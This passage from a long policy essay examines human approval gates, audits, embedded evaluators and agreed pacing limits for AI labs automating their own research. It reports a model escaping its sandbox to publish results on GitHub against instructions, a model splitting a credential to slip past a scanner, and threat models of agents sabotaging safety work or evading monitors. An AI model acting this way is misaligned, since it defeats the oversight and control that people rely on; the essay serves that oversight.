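| Large training run | Money spent, or a model that escapes | How a model that doesn't exist yet will behave | Before the run and at set points during it |
| New model for AI research | The code and findings it has produced | How it behaves over weeks of real work | Before first use and each expansion |
| Wider permissions for agents | Data sent out or deleted | How agents will combine new permissions with old ones | Once for each type of agent |
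| Change to monitoring | Incidents nobody recorded | What the new setup misses | Before any reduction |
| Agents setting research goals | Staff's own sense of the field | Whether the goals are worthwhile | When the agents' budget or scope grows |
| Release | Copies of the model and harm to outsiders | What users will do with it | Before each wider release |

One approval at the start of a training run isn't enough. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's large runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes rules for a hypothetical government-run project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Technical teams would report to the leadership whenever effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown by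 a set factor. A hundredfold increase would trigger six reports if the factor were two, or three reports if it were four.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that the models were aligned.

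Developers can easily overlook the need for human approval before using a new model in research, because the model isn't being released outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour. The company withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

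The episode supports requiring human approval before each expansion, since a small first stage exposed a problem that testing had missed. A post on the blog thezvi warns that the same cycle becomes dangerous if a lab patches each symptom and redeploys without finding the cause. Labs also differ in which tests they finish before broad internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders had finished testing for scheming and cyberattack skills by then, while another said its external safety tests finished afterwards.

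Changes that could reduce monitoring need human approval, but adding monitoring does not. Monitoring is expensive, so a team short of chips will always have a reason to switch some of it off. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, which would be $144,000 a day for a lab running agents on 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each. The approval requirement should cover settings as well as code, since a single test setting caused Anthropic's eleven-month monitoring gap.

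Agents can take over research goals gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. If agents generate 200 ideas and show people only the ten they rank highest, people make the final choice, but the agents have already rejected 95% of the options. A lab could cap the share of its computing power that goes to goals agents have chosen or shortlisted, and require human approval to raise the cap. Agents don't seem close to taking over research goals at OpenAI, where high-level planning is a minimal share of the work researchers hand off to them, according to Fortune (2026).

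Release is the most familiar decision that needs human approval. A lab can shut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

### What makes an approval real

At least one named person must be able to refuse a proposed development step, and everyone involved must know who that is. That can become unclear when a company reorganises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. In either case, a lab should be able to point to a list of the people who can refuse. The person proposing the step shouldn't be on it, and anyone who overrules a refusal should have to explain why to the board in writing.

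Approvers also need enough time, and some evidence from sources other than the team making the proposal and the model under review. If they have only an hour to read a 186-page report, they will have to rely on its summary.

The lab has to set its criteria before the results arrive. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the company had passed the "Critical" threshold in its own safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't count, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another person in the article thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. When informed people can't tell whether a dramatic event meets a criterion, whoever interprets the criterion makes the decision.

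When the evidence is missing or unclear, the default should be to stop. OpenAI now has such a rule for its most serious monitoring alerts. If the teams on call can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule matters most when people are reluctant to take responsibility for halting an expensive run, such as in the middle of the night.

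Finally, the lab needs to record who approved each decision, what evidence they relied on, who objected, and when the approval expires. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the lab set its approval criteria before it saw the results.

### Approving actions, stages or exceptions

If 30,000 agents each take one action a minute, and a person needs five seconds to approve each one, the lab needs 7,500 people working eight-hour shifts. They would soon approve almost everything, as users of Claude Code did. Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can also miss the purpose behind them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner stopped the company's long-running model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so that the whole credential never passed through the scanner. A reviewer who saw only one step at a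 time might have approved each of them.

Approving whole stages takes far less time than approving each decision, and it lets people review a body of evidence at once. Stage approval fails when something changes between approvals, or when the evidence comes from tests that don't resemble the work. A team can also split one large step into several that each fall below the threshold for requiring approval, so the threshold should apply to the total over a month or a quarter.

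Work moves fastest when people intervene only on exceptions, but they can then act only on what the monitoring detects. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most capable models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, so people could not intervene on exceptions in the runs it left out.

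A sensible approach is for people to approve whole stages of work, watch for exceptions within each stage, and individually approve only a few irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset. Approvers might read these requests if they each get five a week instead of 500 a day.

### The 2024 statement and *Bare Minimum Mitigations*

In March 2024, scientists including Turing Award winners met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed a red line that AI systems should not improve themselves or other systems without "explicit human approval and assistance".

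Taken literally, this allows a lot, because an engineer who glances at an agent's change to the next model's training code and clicks "approve" has given explicit approval. The word "assistance" is stricter, because it would rule out an agent doing all the work alone, even if a person approved the result.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* to fill this gap, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policymaking. The paper defines two thresholds and recommends safeguards for labs to have in place before reaching each one.

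A lab reaches the first threshold when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff would halve output, a lab crosses the threshold when AI more than doubles its output. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in March 2026. At that level, giving up AI would reduce output by three-quarters, so Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold. If they overestimated and AI had only multiplied output by 1.5, giving it up would reduce output by a third, and Anthropic would not yet have reached the threshold.

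Clymer and colleagues worry that by this stage misaligned agents could sabotage safety work by planting dangerous goals in training data, falsifying experiments or failing to report another system's bad behaviour. Their first recommendation is therefore that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe. Developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

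Agents might also use the lab's computers for projects of their own, such as research into evading monitors. The second recommendation is to have robust tools for detecting serious misuse of computing and a plan for restricting or shutting down the agents responsible. Both safeguards must withstand agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

A lab reaches the second threshold when agents can rapidly (for example, within a year) improve AI to catastrophic capabilities, meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that labs may never reach this threshold.

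If it does, governments could fall behind events. The third recommendation is therefore that labs rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. The fourth is security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software, because a stolen model could keep improving elsewhere.

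For the first threshold, the suggested indicators are the amount of code that agents write by themselves, whether they can do tasks that would take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. For the second, developers could also track the pace of algorithmic progress and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and run controlled trials of how much agents help employees. Clymer and colleagues propose no single metric for the second threshold because they doubt that anyone can forecast such improvement well.

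The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a lab that crosses one doesn't have to stop. It also doesn't specify who should approve what. Its main addition to the 2024 red line is a requirement that people understand the safety-critical details, which an engineer who clicks approve without reading would not meet.

### What current lab frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold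 gain in effective scale, a year at the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't meet this second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If progress from other sources halved and agents exactly made up the difference, people could have lost much of their role in the work without the lab meeting the test.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

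Anthropic promises to delay development after a model crosses the threshold if the company has a clear lead, or if every serious competitor can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match them. This promise doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but stopping alone might let the least careful developers set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that at this threshold the company will pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap whatever its rivals do, though Anthropic itself says these goals are not hard commitments.

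Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level can't go to customers until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in September 2026 Astra became the first model that the company placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity.

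The framework also covers AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed the red line. Self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator for GPT-5.5. The paper also says the framework never defines a "superhuman research-scientist" or what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI has since signed agreements with outside assessors, but these agreements don't make the framework less vague. In August, the company said it needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

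### Boards and internal audit

Executives who want a model finished have a reason to interpret unclear evidence generously. A board can check them if it has the power to refuse and its members understand enough to know when they should. Hastings-Woodhouse would fill the board of a government-run project with technical experts and give it binding authority over training new models and expanding their permissions. The board would also set limits on automated research. A company's board could reserve the same decisions for itself, though directors who get all their information from management would find it hard to disagree.

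Internal auditors, who work within a company but report directly to the board, could give them another source. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Governance audits cost least and stay valid longest, because decision rights change less often than models do. An auditor could check the last 20 approvals to see whether the criteria were set before the results came in, who supplied the evidence, and how often someone overruled a refusal.

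The paper estimates that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. If a gate became faulty just after an annual audit, about three releases could pass through it before the next audit. More frequent audits interrupt safety and development staff more often. Auditors with deep technical access give better assurance but also create another way for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

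An audit can also confirm that everyone followed the procedure, even when that procedure led to a bad decision. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the review covers only procedure.

### The dispute over keeping people in the loop

Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that labs are planning for less human oversight just as their models become more dangerous. People would read AI-written reports about research done by AI, and each new report would arrive before they had finished the last. She thinks the public would try to stop this plan if they understood it.

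The labs' statements support much of her description. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects people to do less at each step of development. If AI becomes able to build its own successors, people would mostly check what it produces. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also wants people to remain part of the process and safety to limit how fast labs scale up, and he believes no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

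Automating research doesn't by itself reduce human control, since a lab could automate every experiment and still have strict requirements for human approval. Piper's stronger point is that people will depend on AI to understand what they are approving. Promising that people will make the final decision doesn't address that dependence.

Some researchers want to go further. Richard Socher has launched a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, to automate the generation, implementation and validation of research ideas, according to Tokenfeed. One argument for this is speed. If human review takes 20% of a research cycle, automating everything else can make the cycle at most five times faster. A lab that wants a larger speedup has to cut the time spent on review. Speed could also have safety benefits. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will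 need them to defend against other AI.

The other argument is that people may be worse judges than AI. Suppose an AI reviewer makes the right decision 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time. If the person always makes the final decision, the lab's decisions will be right only 80% of the time.

Fewer bad proposals get through if both the AI and a person have to approve them. Suppose the AI wrongly approves 5% of bad proposals and the person 20%. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad proposals get through. But if they wrongly reject good proposals at the same rates, they hold up 24% of them, compared with 5% for the AI alone. The extra delays are worth accepting for a few decisions a month that could do lasting damage, but not for routine code. Most of the benefit disappears if the person reads only the AI's report, because the errors are then no longer independent.

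The 95% figure is also the hardest part to establish. A lab can measure an AI reviewer's accuracy on problems with known answers, but few decisions about whether a model is safe have known answers. Nobody seems to have shown that AI can replace human approval for those decisions. Until someone does, the better way to speed up development is to remove people from decisions that software can check, which would also give them more time for the decisions it can't.

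### One gate from start to finish

A hypothetical lab runs 10,000 research agents, each doing ten jobs a day. A team proposes switching all of them to a newly trained model that should get 30% more done, which is like adding 3,000 agents. At $22 an agent-hour, the cost in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, each week of delay costs the lab about $11 million.

The stakes are high because the agents will help train and test the next model. The lab can quickly switch back to the old model, but it would have to recheck whatever the new one had produced. It can easily test the new model's coding skill, but not its honesty over weeks of work. The proposal therefore needs human approval, and the lab plans to expand the new model's use in steps.

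The heads of safety and security are the approvers, and either can refuse. The head of research, who made the proposal, can't approve it. Before anyone runs a test, they write down four criteria:

- The model takes no serious unauthorised action in 300 realistic test jobs.
- The lab's monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts that testers have told the model to make.
- Two engineers can explain, without AI help, what changed in training and why.
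- None of the safety evidence relies on the new model's judgement of itself.

Two weeks later, the model has met every criterion except the second. The monitor caught 41 of 50 attempts, or 82%. The team points out that with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from 69% to 90%, and asks for approval. The approvers refuse because the team had to show that the monitor was good enough, and this result shows only that it might be.

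Engineers find that the monitor relied on written reasoning, which the new model produces less of. They retrain it to give more weight to actions and test it on 200 new attempts. It catches 184, or 92%, with a likely range of 87% to 95%. This narrowly meets the criterion, so the approvers allow only 500 agents to switch, for four weeks. These agents keep the old permissions and can't work on monitoring or on tests of their own model. The lab labels everything they produce. If nobody renews the approval, the agents return to the old model.

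In the second week, an alert arrives at night. The engineers on call can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, so they pause all 500 agents. Ten hours later, the alert turns out to be a false alarm. The pause has cost about $110,000 of agent time, but the approvers keep the rule.

After four weeks, the agents have done 140,000 jobs without a known serious incident, and the team asks to switch the other 9,500. Allowing for incidents the monitor would miss, the lab can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one job in 43,000 goes seriously wrong. The 10,000 agents together do 100,000 jobs a day, so the trial result is still compatible with two serious incidents a day.

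The approvers extend the switch to 2,000 agents and set another review in four weeks. At that scale, the same rate would mean at most about one incident every two days. They record the failed monitor test, the false alarm and an objection from the head of security, who wanted to stay at 500 agents. They also record that nobody has established whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

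## Outside checks on labs and agreed limits on pace

People outside a lab can't tell whether it sets good criteria for its decisions, keeps to them and records everything, or only claims to, because the same company trains the model, interprets the evidence and chooses what to publish. Rivals can't check the lab's promises either, so those promises give them little reason to slow down.

### What an outside evaluator needs

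Tests of a lab's public products reveal little about how it uses AI in its own research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A lab runs many models at once, so the auditor may examine the best-behaved one while an internal version with fewer safeguards does the research. Someone may connect a new tool to the model a week after the audit. Or the lab may secure its customer-facing products well but leave the servers that hold unreleased models exposed.

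An evaluator needs to test unreleased models, with safeguards on and off, and to read the lab's logs and its records of past decisions and computing use. From the computing records, the evaluator could discover a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews help establish whether staff follow the written procedures.

Evaluators must also be free to publish unwelcome conclusions. Suppose they review ten models and find serious problems in four. If the labs block publication of three of those four reviews, the public sees seven reviews, one of them critical, and concludes that about 14% of models have serious problems instead of 40%.

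How evaluators are paid and chosen also matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships, impose a waiting period on people who move between labs and audit firms, and standardise contracts so that labs can't shop for a friendly auditor. Even if every auditor is honest, an unsafe lab that can shop around is more likely to be approved. If each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the lab, and their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one would approve it.

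Deep access creates a security risk, because an evaluator who holds a lab's secrets becomes another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for running public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A lab can reduce this risk by showing its most sensitive material only on its own premises and only to a few members of the evaluator's team.

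### Four levels of audit

"Audited" can describe anything from a few weeks of testing to years of continuous inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence a particular audit deserves:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents about it | Achievable, with early pilots done |
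| 2, moderate | At least several months | Several systems, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents and staff in different departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, with checks designed to detect deception | Not yet feasible |

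They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the lab's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Audits at the first two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, and only level 4 would rule out serious deception.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor approves a lab's agents on the condition that they can't start training runs, the approval should end on the day the lab allows them to.

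### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report on them in early 2026. The labs later promised to go further by letting evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, it gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access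 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are better than those of METR's October review of the company's risk report, because Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether.

Anthropic has a much larger arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could help with the shortage of qualified evaluators. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from an alarming report than METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no payment from labs apart from free use of their models. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

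Sam Altman also backed employee-like access in September, though OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors fall short of it, according to Mowshowitz.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

The most thorough test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

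The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

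Reasonable alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent increase look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR can't say whether models are improving as quickly at messier work.

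METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without the extra help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation. But METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, so the 80% estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back.

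Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. Access to unreleased models makes that conclusion much harder to defend.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

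The difference matters because a doubled pace is part of the test for the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, a firmer view than METR took in its formal review of the July models. The benchmark data can't settle whether the pace has doubled, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Anthropic would do better to say in advance what it will do when the estimate is this close to double.

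### The redacted evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

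Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If METR published the techniques behind the acceleration, rivals could copy them and the whole industry would speed up. But Anthropic would give the same reason if it wanted to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't check which redactions were necessary. They also can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about parts of the conclusion.

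Cotra argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell competent investigators from lenient ones, and labs find it harder to get away with hiring the lenient ones. Publication also lets labs learn safety practices from one another, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. The redactions at Anthropic prevented much of this, even though METR had the access it needed.

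There are ways to check redacted evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could study the same material and reach its own conclusion before reading METR's. Two matching conclusions would be stronger evidence than one, though the public would still have to trust both organisations. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea.

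### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what staff are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

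The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts may overlap. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something that company rules protect, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against its critics. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the investigation's findings to know whether either happened here.

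Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other staff more guarded. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An assessment that relies on fifteen interviews, as METR's did at Anthropic, could miss a great deal if the interviewees fear for their jobs. A lab could reduce that fear by agreeing with each evaluator, in writing and in advance, on what staff may share and through which channel. It could also require someone outside the management chain to review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator.

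### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally and from models that get around oversight. They must also report on their internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

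New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same wording on internal use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the act covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than the cost of renting 10,000 chips for two days at $3 an hour each.

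Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If AI progress keeps its current pace, those auditors will examine models far more capable than today's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025 and binds only the companies that sign it, though other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, and protect against insiders and against models that steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must report serious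 incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The AI Act isn't explicit about whether it covers internal use.

The American laws have a large gap. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to describe its safeguards and follow that description, but set no minimum standard for those safeguards. A lab with a weak plan could therefore comply fully, while one with an ambitious plan might break the law by missing its own target.

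SB 53 may also miss some important models, because it covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

### A report on internal use

Because the laws leave so much open, Delaney and colleagues set out what a good report on internal use should contain. It considers two sources of harm, an AI system acting by itself and a malicious employee, and asks whether each has the means, the motive and the opportunity:

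| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Skill at research, hacking and concealing its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, and past misbehaviour | Its permissions, and tests of whether monitoring would catch it |
| Employee | What the internal model makes possible that public ones don't | Staff vetting and records of security violations | Who has access at each level, and what the lab logs |

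A lab can argue that its system is safe because it lacks means, motive or opportunity, but some of these arguments last longer than others. An argument from limited means, like the one METR mainly relied on for Anthropic's July models, weakens as models become more capable. Arguments from limited opportunity hold up better if the lab regularly tests its controls by attacking them. Motive is the hardest of the three to measure, but Delaney and colleagues expect it to matter most in the long run, because a very capable and widely used system would probably have both means and opportunity.

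The guide calls for a report whenever a lab starts using a system that is riskier than anything it has released. If a later change undermines the report's argument for safety, the lab has 14 days to update the report. Suppose a lab reports in January that its agents can't start training runs, then lets them do so in February. The agents now have more opportunity to cause harm, so the lab should revise the report within 14 days of the change.

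A quarterly report is still necessary when no single change seems important. If a lab makes twelve small changes in a quarter and each raises the risk by 5%, the increases compound to about 80%.

The report should also present the strongest arguments against its conclusion, state how uncertain it is, and explain any missing evidence. The part about employees should go to regulators confidentially, because describing publicly how the lab detects theft would help thieves.

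Delaney and colleagues ask a lab to prove that internal use adds little to the risk from AI that is already public, not that the risk is zero. This standard makes the report easier to write, but it could become too lenient. If each public release raised the baseline slightly, a lab could truthfully report a small added risk every time while the total risk kept growing.

### Why a faster pace leaves less time for oversight

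Even a well-informed outsider can't do much if development moves faster than anyone can review it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, describes how this could happen. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but labs could add the equivalent of millions more by copying AI researchers and running them in parallel. These AI researchers would build better ones, which would speed up the work again. Years of progress might then take months or less. The paper's authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

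If everything sped up tenfold, major model releases would be about 11 days apart instead of 110, and a four-week trial of one model would still be running when the next two arrived. The lab would have to shorten the trial, let AI judge the results or delay the new models.

The evidence for such an explosion is still preliminary. Experiments take time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. GovAI expects the feedback could overcome these obstacles, but doesn't treat this as certain.

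One of its proposals is a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which embedded auditors could help to enforce. METR's work at Anthropic shows how difficult enforcement would be. If the limit had been 1.5 times the historical pace, Anthropic would have kept to it under some of METR's methods and broken it under others, using the same data. Labs and auditors would have to agree on the benchmarks and the calculation before anyone knew the results.

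### Amodei's call to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Labs would slow down when safety falls behind, but this trigger is loose because they can disagree about whether that has happened. He also proposed embedding outside evaluators in each lab to verify that it keeps its promises.

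METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before in the same period. This doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, because he was calling for labs to slow down together. Anthropic had already said in June that it didn't want to slow down alone because a pause by one lab would simply change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

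If rivals don't slow down, one lab's pause can't delay the frontier by more than that lab's lead. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. The rival catches up after three months and then takes the lead. The world's best model arrives only three months later than it would have, and the rival builds it instead of the lab that cared enough to pause.

The same applies to countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

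This is a strong objection to relying on a long pause by one lab, but not to every pause. A lab that stops for two weeks to repair its monitoring makes its own models safer whatever its rivals do, and keeps most of its lead. A three-month pause could also be valuable if researchers used the time well.

Anthropic wants labs in several countries to be able to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. It concedes that such a stop would be harder to verify than compliance with an arms-control treaty. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and each lab has a large incentive to continue in secret.

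### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. Before passing a limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

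Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

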